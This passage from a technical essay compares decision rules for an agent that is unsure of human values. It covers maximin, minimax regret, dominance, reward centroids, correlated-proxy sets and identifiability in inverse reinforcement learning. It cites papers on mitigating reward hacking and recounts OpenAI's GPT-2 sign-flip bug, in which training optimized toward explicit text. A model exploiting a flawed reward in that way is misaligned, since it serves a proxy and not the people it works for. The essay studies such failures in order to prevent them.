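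Minimax regret can also select the baseline. If C had the value −10 instead of −5, the agent would aim for m = 0 with the original pair. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026) gives conditions under which doing nothing is the only optimal policy under both the minimax and minimax-regret criteria. Doing nothing may be too cautious. In the paper's two toy models, a rule with a somewhat worse worst case does substantially better than doing nothing over most of the range of possibilities.

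### Regret in language-model training

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares the two criteria for training language models on human feedback. In this training, a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and the language model then learns to produce responses with high predicted reward. Because the predictions are imperfect, the predicted reward can keep rising while the actual quality of the responses falls.

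To allow for such errors, Wang and colleagues admit every reward function within a distance δ of the learned one, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all possible responses to a prompt. In the running example, we can treat A, B and C as three responses with learned rewards of 10, 0 and −5. With δ = 50, the admitted set contains many constant functions. It also contains −u, which is 30 away from u.

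Under maximin, the worst reward function takes all 50 units away from the most likely response. The score is E[u | π] minus 50 times the highest probability, and the agent does best by giving each response a probability of 1/3. It makes no use of the learned ranking. For minimax regret with a large δ, Wang and colleagues derive the formula

probability of response i = 1/n + (learned reward of i − average learned reward)/δ,

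where n is the number of responses. This gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The ranking survives even though the set contains its reversal, because most of the admitted functions are not reversals and the set is centered on u. As δ grows, the probabilities still approach 1/3 each.

In the experiments, Wang and colleagues scored the trained models with a separate "gold" reward model. The regret method reached a peak score of 1.43 and the maximin method 0.79. Maximin did worse than GRPO and PPO, two standard methods with no protection against reward errors, which reached 1.27 and 1.20. These results come from one benchmark. The best regret method also increased δ as the language model moved away from its starting point, so the choice of criterion may not explain the whole gap.

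### Rules that only discard options

Another approach is to discard clearly bad policies and accept that several may remain. The weakest such rule is *strict dominance*, which discards a policy only if some other policy has a higher expected value under every hypothesis. All policies have the same value under a constant hypothesis, so including even one prevents this rule from discarding anything. An opposed pair, u and −u, has the same effect because any policy that does better than another under u does worse under −u.

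This failure also affects more sophisticated rules. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast three rules for agents with a credal set: maximin, *maximality* and *E-admissibility*. All three reject an option if another has greater expected utility under every distribution in the set. If one of those distributions puts all its weight on a constant hypothesis, all options have equal expected utility under it, so this requirement rules out none of them.

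*Weak dominance* copes better with constants. It discards a policy if another is at least as good under every hypothesis and strictly better under at least one. With u and a constant, A weakly dominates B and C, so only A remains. Adding a constant never changes which policies weakly dominate others, because all policies are equal under it. An opposed pair, v and −v, can prevent weak dominance, because one policy can then dominate another only if the two have the same expected value under v. With u and −u alone, the rule therefore discards nothing.

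The order of the steps therefore matters. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, first discards weakly dominated options, then applies maximin or another rule to the rest. With u and the constant 0, this breaks the tie between A and B in favor of A. The designer doesn't need a tie-breaking utility, but the method doesn't help with an opposed pair such as u and −u.

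E-admissibility keeps every option that is optimal under at least one distribution in the credal set. Without the first step, a constant makes it keep A, B and C, since all three are optimal under the distribution that gives the constant probability 1. A designer who is willing to use probabilities can fix this by having every distribution give u a probability of at least 1% and the constant the rest. A is then the only optimal option under each distribution.

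If the hypotheses are u and −u, giving each a minimum probability of 1% does not exclude the other two options, because the credal set still contains the 50-50 mixture, under which all three options are optimal. To keep only A, the designer must require u to be more probable than −u under every distribution in the set.

Maximin and E-admissibility can also disagree about an option that is safe but never best. Troffaes gives an example with six bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%. Maximin picks a bet that pays 2.35 either way. E-admissibility rejects that bet because, for every probability in the range, some other bet has a higher expected payoff. The baseline B is similar in that it is best under neither u nor −u, and is optimal only under the exact 50-50 mixture.

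Troffaes also notes that E-admissibility and maximality keep fewer options as the credal set shrinks, whereas maximin usually picks a single option even in complete ignorance. A list of acceptable options is useful if a person will choose from it, but an agent acting alone needs another rule to make the final choice.

### Expected value

An agent with exact probabilities can maximize expected value. As in the previous section, −u then only reduces the weight of u. Constant hypotheses don't affect the choice, because they add the same number to every policy's expected value. If u has probability p and −u has probability q, the agent picks A whenever p is greater than q, even if p is 2%, q is 1% and constants have the other 97%.

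The objection is that a tiny difference in probability can determine the agent's choice. With 50.1% on u and 49.9% on −u, the agent picks A with no hedging. With the numbers reversed, it picks C. Maximin was supposed to help a designer who can't defend such precise numbers. The units also matter. If the second hypothesis is −3u, the agent picks A only when u is more than three times as probable as −3u.

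### Rewards without an upper limit

The calculations so far used a fixed unit for each hypothesis, but inverse reinforcement learning often does not determine one. If a person's choices are always optimal under one reward function, they are also optimal under that function multiplied by any positive number. The feasible reward set therefore has no upper limit, which can make minimax regret useless.

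*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies an agent that watches an expert in one environment and must then act in another. In the first environment, the expert's policy has zero regret under every feasible reward function, so the agent can copy it. In the new environment, those reward functions may not share an optimal policy.

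Their counterexample has a starting state with three possible actions, and the expert takes the first. Two families of reward functions explain this, each with a size k that can be any positive number:

- r₁ gives 0 for every action in the starting state and k for every action elsewhere. In the old environment, every policy is optimal under it.
- r₂ gives k for the first action in the starting state and for every action in one other state, and 0 for everything else. The expert's choice is optimal under it.

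In the new environment, an agent that always takes the first action earns nothing under r₁, while the best policy earns k at every step after the first. If a reward loses 10% of its value with each step of delay, the agent's regret is 9k. Under r₂, always taking the first action is worth 10k, and the other two actions are worth nothing. Any policy that sometimes takes another action loses a fixed share of that 10k. Since k has no limit, every policy has infinite worst-case regret, so they all tie.

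Every policy is optimal under r₁ in the old environment, so r₁ gives no more guidance there than a constant hypothesis. It isn't constant in the new environment, so it affects the minimax regret calculation.

The feasible reward functions remain unbounded even if the expert is Boltzmann-rational. The expert's choice probabilities fix how much better one action is than another in the old environment, but each state can still have an arbitrary value. The feasible reward functions compensate for these values so that they don't affect choices in the old environment. This compensation no longer works if the same actions lead to different states in the new environment.

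The obvious repair is to limit the size of the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli describe an earlier method that requires every reward to lie between −1 and 1 and then minimizes the worst-case regret. They object that it is unclear what bias this limit introduces compared with another. In the running example, the choice of limit changes the agent's target. If every hypothesis's values must stay within 1 of the baseline, the largest multiples of u and −u are u/10 and −u/10. These have equal units, so the agent aims for m = 2.5 as before. If instead only gains over the baseline are limited to 1, the largest multiples are u/10 and −u/5, and the agent aims for m = 0.

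The worst-case regret is also hard to compute. For a fixed policy, finding the reward function that gives it the lowest value is a linear problem, but the regret also includes the value of the best alternative policy, which changes with the reward function. Wang and colleagues avoided this difficulty only because their set has a special structure.

The table compares the rules. "Unbounded scale" means that every positive multiple of a hypothesis is also in the set.

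| Rule | Negated pair u and −u | Constant added to u | Unbounded scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin, baseline at 0 | Aims for E[u] = 0 | A and B tie | Any expected loss is infinitely bad; all other policies tie |
| Minimax regret | Aims for E[u] = 2.5 if units are equal | No effect | Infinite for every policy if hypotheses disagree about the best one |
| E-admissibility, all distributions | Keeps every option | Keeps every option | No effect, but limits on the probabilities lose their force |
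| Strict dominance | Discards nothing | Discards nothing | No effect |
| Weak dominance | Discards nothing | No effect | No effect |
| Expected value | Picks A if u is more probable | No effect | The largest multiples dominate, and the average may not exist |

Only weak dominance is unaffected by both constant hypotheses and the scale of each hypothesis, but it often fails to select an option. The rules that do choose between u and −u need either a common unit or a zero point.

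### Planning with an average reward

Lazzati and Metelli propose averaging the regret over a bounded part of the feasible set instead of taking the worst case. The average is much easier to compute. Regret is the best achievable value minus the policy's value, and the agent's choice affects only the policy's value. Expected value is also linear in the reward function, so the policy with the lowest average regret is the best policy for the average reward function, which they call the *centroid*.

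The average still depends on the limits of the set. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 favors some behaviors. One of their environments has two states, two actions in each and almost no discounting of delayed rewards. One of its four deterministic policies is optimal for only a sixth of the reward functions, whereas a neutral weighting would make it optimal for a quarter. Their alternative limits the total value an optimal agent can expect and the loss from taking a worse action. They prove that each policy is then optimal for an equal share of the set, although this may no longer hold if the environment changes.

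If an expert always picks a best option, the rescaled centroid gives 1 to the action the expert took in each visited state and 0 to the others. This is the reward for copying described in the first section. The 27 functions show how averaging produces it. If a person picks A, 14 of them remain. Their average gives A the value 4/7 and gives B and C −3/14 each, which removes any difference between B and C.

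A Boltzmann-rational expert reveals more, because how often she chooses each option also shows how she ranks the ones she usually avoids. The centroid then gives each action the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the most common action. The person in the first section chose A, B and C with probabilities 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so their values are about 0, −1 and −1.5. These values equal u/10 − 1, so the centroid recovers her preferences exactly.

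Lazzati and Metelli tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid where an expert moves between cells. In the new environment, each arrow moves the agent in the opposite direction. In the cells the expert had visited, the centroid policies mostly repeated the expert's actions, much like a policy designed to imitate the expert as closely as possible.

They prove that planning with the centroid in the original environment is optimal under the expert's true reward if the model of the expert is right. This guarantee doesn't extend to new environments, and they note that earlier research found errors there with the logarithmic reward for a closely related model of the expert. For an expert who always picks a best option, their algorithm gives every action the same reward in states the expert never visited.

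## Can the set be defined so that such hypotheses never enter?

A designer can define the admitted set to exclude negated and constant hypotheses before anyone collects data about the person. The weakest condition of this kind is Gilboa and Schmeidler's non-degeneracy axiom, which requires only one strict preference, such as tea over coffee. Their proof uses the axiom to fix a scale by choosing a utility function that gives some outcomes values below −1 and others values above 1, which no rescaling of a constant function can do.

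If the designer applies the same condition to each value hypothesis, it excludes the constant hypotheses but not the negated ones, because someone with utility −u strictly prefers some acts to others whenever someone with utility u does.

The condition does little even against constants. Suppose the admitted set contains c·u for every c above 0 and up to 1, with A, B and C worth 10, 0 and −5 under u. None of these functions is constant, but the value of A can be as close to 0 as we like, so A's worst case is 0 and it ties with B, just as it would if the set contained the constant 0. To prevent this, the definition must set a minimum size for some difference in value between outcomes, and it must also fix the direction of that difference to exclude negations.

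### When more money is better

*Preference robust optimization* does both. It is a method for making decisions for someone whose attitude to risk is only partly known, by using the worst utility function in a set. An investor's adviser, for example, knows that she prefers more money to less but not how much risk she would accept. The adviser admits functions on the amounts between a lowest amount L and a highest amount H, with

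u(L) = 0, u(H) = 1, and u never decreasing in between.

The two endpoint equations alone exclude constants and negations. A constant can't be both 0 and 1. A reversed function k − c·u, with c positive, equals k at L, so k must be 0. Its value at H is then −c, which is negative and so can't be 1. The equations also prevent several hypotheses from canceling into a constant, because any weighted average of admitted functions is also 0 at L and 1 at H.

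They fix the unit as well as the zero point, so no rescaled copy of u can enter the set. Wu and Xu (2022), in *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent*, give an example of the problem this avoids. In a standard model of how much of an uncertain income to spend now, u and 100u represent the same preferences but lead to completely different spending.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Maccheroni's theorem and credit Armbruster and Delage with developing it into an optimization method. The usual practice had been to ask a person to choose between lotteries and fit one utility function to her answers. According to Liu, Chen and Xu (2021), in *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, Armbruster and Delage objected that the answers often don't determine a single function, and that relying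 on one approximation is risky when others nearby are also plausible. They instead used the set of all functions that fit her answers and have a suitable general shape, such as concave for someone who is risk-averse.

*Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption about shape because a wrong shape would bias the result. It keeps the endpoints and the rule that u never decreases.

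Without an assumption about the shape of u, the worst case can be absurd. Let L be $0 and H be $100. Some admitted functions stay at 0, or as close to it as we like, for every amount below $100, so a lottery's score is its chance of paying $100. The agent would rather have a 1% chance of $100 than $99 for certain. If the designer also assumes that u is concave, the lowest admitted function is the straight line from 0 at $0 to 1 at $100, and a lottery's score is its expected payment divided by 100. The agent therefore ignores risk, even if all it knows about its client is that they dislike it.

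A single answer from the client helps a lot. If she prefers a certain $30 to a coin flip between $0 and $100, then u($30) is at least 0.5, and a certain $99 scores at least 0.5 even without concavity. Zhang and colleagues automate the choice of questions. They describe u by its increases between neighboring amounts on a list, and each answer rules out part of the set of possible increases. The worst case may still be too pessimistic, so they take a central member of the remaining set as their best estimate and limit how far the worst case can be from it.

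### What could replace money

This works for money because everyone agrees on the ranking of all the sure outcomes, from L to H, and only the sizes of the gaps between them are unknown. An agent that is unsure what to value doesn't have that ranking.

Wu and colleagues extend the approach from money to outcomes with two attributes. They require u to be non-decreasing in each attribute, with value 0 when both are at their worst and 1 when both are at their best. Health care is a natural application because it often uses several measures of quality of life. The condition would also exclude all three of the city's hypotheses about parks and roads from the earlier example, because each gave a negative value to more of something.

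But two hypotheses that meet the condition can still be negations of each other over the available options. Suppose one hypothesis values only parks and another values only roads. Both meet the condition, but if the city's total budget is fixed, the city can only move money between parks and roads, and every move is a gain under one hypothesis and an equal loss under the other.

The condition also requires attributes that are good in all circumstances. Liu, Chen and Xu point out that wearing a mask had a very different utility at the peak of the COVID-19 epidemic than in normal times. "More masks" would therefore be a poor attribute, and a designer would have to use something like health instead.

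For whole outcomes, the designer could choose two extremes. Let L be a world where everyone suffers and dies young, and H one where everyone has a long and happy life. Hardly any hypothesis worth considering ranks L above H, so it costs little to require u(L) = 0 and u(H) = 1. The trouble is that the agent's real options are probably somewhere in between, where the requirement has little force:

| Hypothesis | L | A | B | C | H |
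|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three hypotheses meet the endpoint condition. If the agent can only choose among A, B and C, the second hypothesis is a negation of the first, and the third is constant. With the third in the set, every policy has a worst case of 0.

The designer could use the agent's own options as endpoints, with C as L and A as H. Then A has value 1 under every hypothesis and the agent picks it, but only because the designer has already decided that A is best. The endpoints therefore help most when neither is one of the agent's current options and the designer can rank many outcomes between them. Even then, setting u(H) − u(L) to 1 under every hypothesis assumes that the gap matters equally under all of them, and preferences alone can't support that assumption.

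### Hypotheses that correlate with a proxy

A designer who can't rank the outcomes may still have a rough measure of what is good, called a *proxy reward* in reinforcement learning. For example, the designer of a traffic controller might reward the speed of the cars when the real aim is short commutes. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, include in the set every reward function that has a given positive correlation r with the proxy. They take the notion of a correlated proxy from Laidlaw and colleagues, who measure the correlation over the states and actions that occur under a *reference policy*, an existing way of behaving.

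The set contains every reward function that, under the reference policy, has mean M, standard deviation V, and correlation r with the proxy.

Negating R changes the sign of its correlation, so −R has correlation −r and isn't in the set when r is positive. Adding a constant to −R doesn't change its correlation, so that function is excluded too. A constant function has a standard deviation of 0, so it fails the requirement that V be positive, and its correlation would be 0 divided by 0. If V could be arbitrarily small, the ties from the c·u example would return.

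The admitted hypotheses also cannot cancel each other out to leave a constant. Multiplying any admitted R by P and averaging gives rV, so doing the same to any weighted average of them also gives rV, whereas a constant would give 0.

In the running example, let u be the proxy and let the reference policy choose A, B and C with probability 1/3 each. Every admitted function is then a sum of two parts: r times P, and √(1 − r²) times some pattern that is uncorrelated with P. With only three options there is just one such pattern, which can have either sign, so the set has two members. For r = 0.4, M = 0 and V = 1, they are:

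| Function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy P | 1.34 | −0.27 | −1.07 |
| First admitted reward | 0.11 | 1.17 | −1.28 |
| Second admitted reward | 0.96 | −1.38 | 0.42 |

B is the best option under one reward and the worst under the other. But a lottery with a 3/4 chance of A and a 1/4 chance of B is worth about 0.37 under both, while the reference policy is worth 0. Choosing A for certain guarantees only 0.11. The lottery is the maximin choice for every r between 0 and about 0.76. Above that, the proxy is reliable enough for the agent to choose A for certain.

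Liu and colleagues derive a formula for the worst case that applies to any number of options:

M + V·(r·e − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − e²)),

where e is the policy's expected value under P, and χ² measures how far its choices depart from the reference policy's. The first term rewards a high proxy score. The second penalizes any departure from the reference policy that doesn't serve the proxy. M and V shift and stretch the score of every policy alike, so they don't affect the choice.

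The method works only if the reference policy's behavior varies. If the policy always shuts down, the proxy doesn't vary under it and the correlation is undefined. And if the policy never takes some action, the admitted rewards can give that action any value, so maximin avoids it because the possible loss has no limit. The method can therefore improve on the reference policy by taking the same actions more or less often, but it can't justify a new one.

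### How the correlated set performed

Liu and colleagues' algorithm first runs the reference policy to estimate the proxy's mean and standard deviation. It then repeatedly runs the current policy, trains a neural network to estimate how much more often that policy takes each action than the reference policy does, and adjusts the policy to raise the worst-case score. The comparison method, Laidlaw and colleagues' ORPO, maximizes the proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy.

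The five test problems were traffic control, pandemic restrictions, blood glucose control, a small game about watering tomatoes, and training a language model on human feedback. In the last of these, a reward model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the truth. Both scores in the table are in standard deviations above or below the reference policy:

| Problem | r | True reward, ORPO | True reward, maximin | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, maximin |
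|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Maximin had the better worst case in all five problems but the lower true reward in three of them. These worst cases leave out runs that reached states the reference policy never visits.

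However, every worst case in the table is negative, while the reference policy scores 0 under every admitted reward. By the maximin criterion, the reference policy is better than any of the trained policies, so the algorithm didn't find the maximin policy for its set. The set allows a cautious improvement in the three-option example, but in these problems the training went well past any such point.

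The results also depend heavily on r, which Liu and colleagues have no principled way to choose. They trained policies with nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, and kept the one with the best worst case. They report results for all nine values on the four problems other than the language model. The maximin policy earned more true reward than the reference policy in only 13 of these 36 settings. In the tomato game, the reference policy earned 5.96, while the maximin policy earned 8.24 with r at 0.4 and 0.16 with r at 0.7.

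If the designer can obtain the true reward for a sample of actions, Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from the sample and using the lower end of its confidence interval. Underestimating r is safer than overestimating it because, for a policy with a positive expected proxy score, the worst case improves as r rises. A guarantee for a low r therefore still holds if the real correlation is higher.

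### Balls around an estimated reward

Another way to use an estimate is to admit every function close to it, as Wang and colleagues did. In the *maximum norm*, a ball of radius δ around the estimate u contains every function v that differs from u by at most δ on each option. If A's value under u exceeds B's by g, then v can be δ lower than u on A and δ higher on B, so the gap under v can be anything from g − 2δ to g + 2δ. The gap can vanish when 2δ = g and reverse when 2δ is larger than g.

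Since A is worth 10 and B is worth 0, the ball contains a function that values them equally once δ reaches 5. The range of u is 15, so the ball first contains a constant function at δ = 7.5, with the value 2.5 everywhere. For any larger δ, it also contains weak negations of u. At δ = 9, these include 3 − u/5, which gives A, B and C the values 1, 3 and 4. A full-size negation, 5 − u, is included once δ reaches 15.

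Whether this affects the agent depends on the zero point. If the designer leaves the functions as they are, the worst one for every policy is u − δ, so maximin picks A however large δ is. If the designer first shifts each function to give the baseline B the value 0, A's worst case is 10 − 2δ, and the agent chooses B once δ is above 5.

Minimax regret has the same threshold. Wang and colleagues derive the largest regret for balls in any of a family of norms. In the maximum norm, it is the highest value, over all options i, of

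u(i) − E[u | π] + 2δ·(1 − the probability that π picks i).

An agent that picks A for certain has a largest regret of 0 until δ reaches 5, and 2δ − 10 after that. At δ = 10, picking A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4 lowers its largest regret from 10 to 7.5.

A ball therefore excludes reversals only between options whose estimated values differ by more than 2δ. For smaller gaps, the designer needs another reason to trust the ranking. Wu and Xu combine the two approaches for money. They use a ball around an estimated utility function but admit only the functions in it that never decrease, so no admitted function assigns higher utility to less money, however large the ball is.

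### When the truth is outside the set

A worst-case score covers only the functions in the set, so it guarantees nothing if the definition excludes the true utility. This happened on a small scale when Liu and colleagues tested a narrower set, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In the traffic problem, the policy trained on this set had a worst case 0.20 above the reference policy, which appeared to guarantee an improvement. But the features came from the proxy, which used speed where the true reward used commuting time. With the true reward's features, the same policy's worst case was −0.12. In the pandemic problem, where the proxy left out political costs, the worst case fell from 0.65 to −0.17.

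The mistake can also be as simple as a wrong sign in the code. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's language model GPT-2 on human judgments of its text. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) recounts how a code change flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty meant to keep the text close to the original model's. The model therefore kept writing natural language while optimizing for the opposite of what people wanted. The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only that kind of text. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

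This training used a single reward function, not a worst case over a set, but a set built around the flipped reward would have had the same problem. Suppose the true utility is u, the coded proxy is −u, the reference policy picks each option with probability 1/3, and r is 0.4. The correlated set then excludes u because its correlation with the proxy is −1. The maximin policy picks B with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.6. It improves on the reference policy under every admitted reward, but its expected value under u is −3, compared with about 1.7 for the reference policy.

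A less drastic failure in the same project is closer to the kind that correlated sets are meant to handle. OpenAI had asked the people judging summaries to check only for accuracy. These judges preferred sentences copied whole from the original text, so the models learned to copy. Copying makes a summary accurate, so this reward was probably still positively correlated with summary quality.

Admitting both the coded reward and its negation would have protected against the flipped sign. With the original GPT-2 as the baseline, a maximin agent would have had no reason to move away from it. But the agent would have had no reason to move with the correct code either, so this protection would also have prevented useful training. A much simpler safeguard is to check before training that the coded reward correctly ranks two texts that everyone ranks the same way, such as a friendly sentence and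 an explicit one. This applies the endpoint condition to the code itself, and it works as long as the check doesn't rely on the same faulty line.

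## What does behavior rule out if the person is assumed to choose well?

A definition can exclude a reversed hypothesis only if the designer already knows part of the correct ranking. A person's behavior is another source of that knowledge, since someone who picks A over B probably prefers A. Suppose the designer knows how the person would act in every situation and by what rule she chooses, and that the rule favors what is better for her. Real data provides less than this, because observations are limited and nobody knows exactly how rational a person is. Any hypothesis that remains possible under these assumptions therefore can't be ruled out by any amount of ordinary data.

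### A person who always picks a best option

Ng and Russell worked out this case in 2000, in the paper that formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning. A person moves between states, such as the rooms of a building, and receives the reward R(s) whenever she arrives in state s. Her policy π names an action for each state, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number below 1. Let P_a be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, and P_π the same matrix under her policy. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result, π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

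(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state,

where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state to someone who follows π. Multiplying it by P_π gives the value of acting as she does, and multiplying it by P_a gives the value of taking action a once and then returning to π. The inequalities therefore mean that no single departure from her policy pays. If she only chooses once among A, B and C, and picks A, they reduce to v(A) ≥ v(B) and v(A) ≥ v(C).

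A reward of zero everywhere makes the left-hand side zero, so it satisfies the inequalities for every policy. So does any constant reward c, because every state is then worth c/(1 − γ) and it makes no difference where she goes next.

Replacing R with −R reverses the sign of the left-hand side of each inequality. If one of her choices was strictly better than an alternative under R, then −R violates the corresponding inequality. R and −R can both be feasible only if the left-hand side is zero for every state and action, in which case every policy is equally good under R.

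A reward can make every policy optimal without being constant. Lazzati and Metelli's r₁ gave nothing in the starting state and k everywhere else, and in the old environment every policy was optimal under it. The same is true of −r₁, so both are in the feasible set. In the new environment, the agent can stay in the starting state, and leaving is optimal under one reward while staying is optimal under the other. Perfect knowledge of optimal behavior therefore excludes the negation of a reward that mattered to the person's choices, but it allows both a reward and its negation if they matter only in other environments.

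In the original environment, a maximin agent can always copy the person. If the baseline has value 0 under every hypothesis, her policy has a value of at least 0 under every feasible reward. The constant 0 is also feasible, so copying her has a worst-case value of 0, the same as shutting down. Excluding constant functions doesn't change this, because the function that gives A and B the value 0 and C the value −1 is also consistent with her choosing A.

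### What more environments can add

Amin and Singh study an observer who can watch the same agent in several environments, such as a psychologist who rebuilds a mouse's maze. They distinguish two reasons why behavior may fail to determine a reward. One is *experimental unidentifiability*, where two rewards with different incentives fit the same behavior in the environments seen so far. A mouse that takes the shortest path to one corner may care only about that corner, or it may also like a second spot on the way.

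*Representational unidentifiability* covers differences between rewards that behavior could not reveal in any environment. If R fits the behavior, so does αR + c for any positive α and any constant c, and a constant reward fits any behavior. Amin and Singh prove that two rewards lead to the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when they become identical after range normalization, which sets every constant reward to 0.

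An observer who can build any environment can remove the experimental kind completely by using more environments. Amin and Singh's algorithm first finds the best state with a knockout tournament. It pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay or switch to the other state in the pair. An agent that stays in s shows that s is at least as good as the other state. One environment can hold all the pairs at once, so each environment halves the number of candidates. A second tournament finds the worst state.

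The algorithm then measures the other states with lotteries, as the holiday example did for Bangkok. In each state s, the agent can stay for good or accept a lottery that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Its choice shows whether α should go up or down, so each environment halves the remaining range for every state at once. With 1,000 states and a precision of 1% of the full range, the whole procedure, including both tournaments, takes about 27 environments, with ten for each tournament and seven for the lotteries.

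None of this rules out constant rewards, because someone who is indifferent to everything may behave in any way, including exactly like someone with reward R. An algorithm that always recognized indifferent people would therefore misjudge some people who do care. Amin and Singh respond by redefining success so that the algorithm must recover the reward if it isn't constant, and may output anything if it is. They add that observers usually want to explain an agent they believe to be non-trivial.

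This is reasonable for an algorithm that outputs a single reward, but a maximin agent uses the whole set. Even after every possible experiment, that set contains α·u for every positive α, along with the constant 0, so A ties with the baseline B, as before.

Range normalization excludes the constant hypothesis by requiring every hypothesis to have a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. This requirement made the agent gamble between extremes when a function and its negation were both possible, but here the person's behavior has already ruled out one of the two. The requirement still assumes that the person cares about something, which her behavior can't confirm.

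Most observers can't build any environment they like. For a limited choice of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy algorithm that always picks the one with the largest guaranteed cut in the volume of the feasible set. They tested it on a simulated agent in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, where one square had reward 10, five had reward 1 and the rest had 0. The observer could only decide where to put walls. The error was the largest mistake about any square, averaged over 20 simulations:

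| Method | Mazes observed | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Best single maze out of 100 | 1 | above 5 |
| Best method with random mazes | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice of mazes | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice of mazes | 25 | 0.27 |

Adding more mazes yields a large gain, but the gain comes from removing experimental unidentifiability. The volume of the feasible set doesn't measure progress in ruling out constant rewards. Those rewards form a line, which has no volume in a 100-dimensional space, so the volume could fall to zero while the set still contained every constant reward.

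### A person whose choices vary

If the person is Boltzmann-rational, her choices rule out more hypotheses. A constant hypothesis predicts that she picks every option equally often, so any lasting difference between the frequencies refutes it. In the first section's example, if the designer knows β and her exact choice probabilities, only u and its shifted copies u + c fit, which also excludes −u.

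Boltzmann rationality adds the assumption that an indifferent person chooses each option with equal probability, whereas an indifferent optimizer may break ties however she likes. Someone who always takes the nearest chair out of habit, and doesn't care where she sits, would violate this assumption. Under the model, her choices would imply a strong preference for that chair.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, extend the analysis to many steps. Their person maximizes her discounted reward plus λ times the *entropy* of her choices, a measure of how evenly she spreads them. She then picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(its long-run value/λ), so 1/λ plays the role of β. Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards that fit her policy are exactly those of the form

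f(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·Σ_{s′} T(s′|s, a)·v(s′),

where T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and v can be any function of the state. The first term reflects how often she takes the action. The other two contain the arbitrary state values mentioned earlier and the adjustment that keeps them from affecting her choices. With 10 states and two actions there are 20 rewards to find. Her behavior provides 10 independent numbers, which leaves 10 free.

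If a reward f fits her behavior, these free numbers can't make −f fit too in the same environment. Any two rewards in the set differ by an expression of the form w(s) − γ·Σ T(s′|s, a)·w(s′), which, taken as a reward, makes all actions in a state equally good in the long run. If f and −f both fit, their difference 2f would have this form, so f would predict that she chooses evenly among the actions in every state. As long as she doesn't, −f is excluded, and so is every constant reward.

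Several of the remaining hypotheses also can't cancel each other out together. An average of rewards in the set has the same form, with the average of their functions v, so it also predicts her actual behavior and can't be constant. This doesn't hold for the feasible set of an optimal person, because that set contains the constant rewards.

Over a long run, the terms with v add up to v's value in the starting state, whichever policy the agent follows. So once the designer sets the baseline to 0 under every hypothesis, each policy has the same value under all of them. A maximin agent then picks the policy that is best for the person.

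### What each model leaves open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, classify the remaining ambiguity for the three most common models of choice. They allow the reward to depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action, which leaves two ways to change it without affecting the behavior of someone whose choices vary:

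- *Potential shaping* adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, for any function Φ. This is the same freedom as v in Cao and colleagues' formula.
- *Redistribution* moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. It can also set the reward for an impossible transition to any number.

| How the person chooses | Rewards that fit her behavior | What they agree on in that environment |
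|---|---|---|
| Takes all the best actions and no others | All rewards with the same best actions in every state | Which policies are best |
| Boltzmann-rational | Those related by potential shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Maximizes reward plus entropy | Those related by potential shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |

The model in the first row is optimistic about how much an observer can learn. If the person always breaks ties the same way, an observer can't tell which of the actions she avoids are just as good as the ones she takes, and may not learn which policies are best.

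All three models assume that the person favors better options. In the two models where her choices vary, this means that β or λ is positive. Reversing the signs of both β and the reward leaves her behavior unchanged, as the first section showed, and the same holds for λ. Her behavior therefore doesn't determine the direction of her preferences without this assumption.

If the person is assumed to choose well, the exact value of β in the Boltzmann model matters little. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer with the wrong positive β still infers the correct ranking of all policies, even if the true β varies with the reward. No other error in the model is guaranteed to preserve the ranking. An observer who only needs to find the best policies can do so if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. Neither result covers a person who favors worse options.

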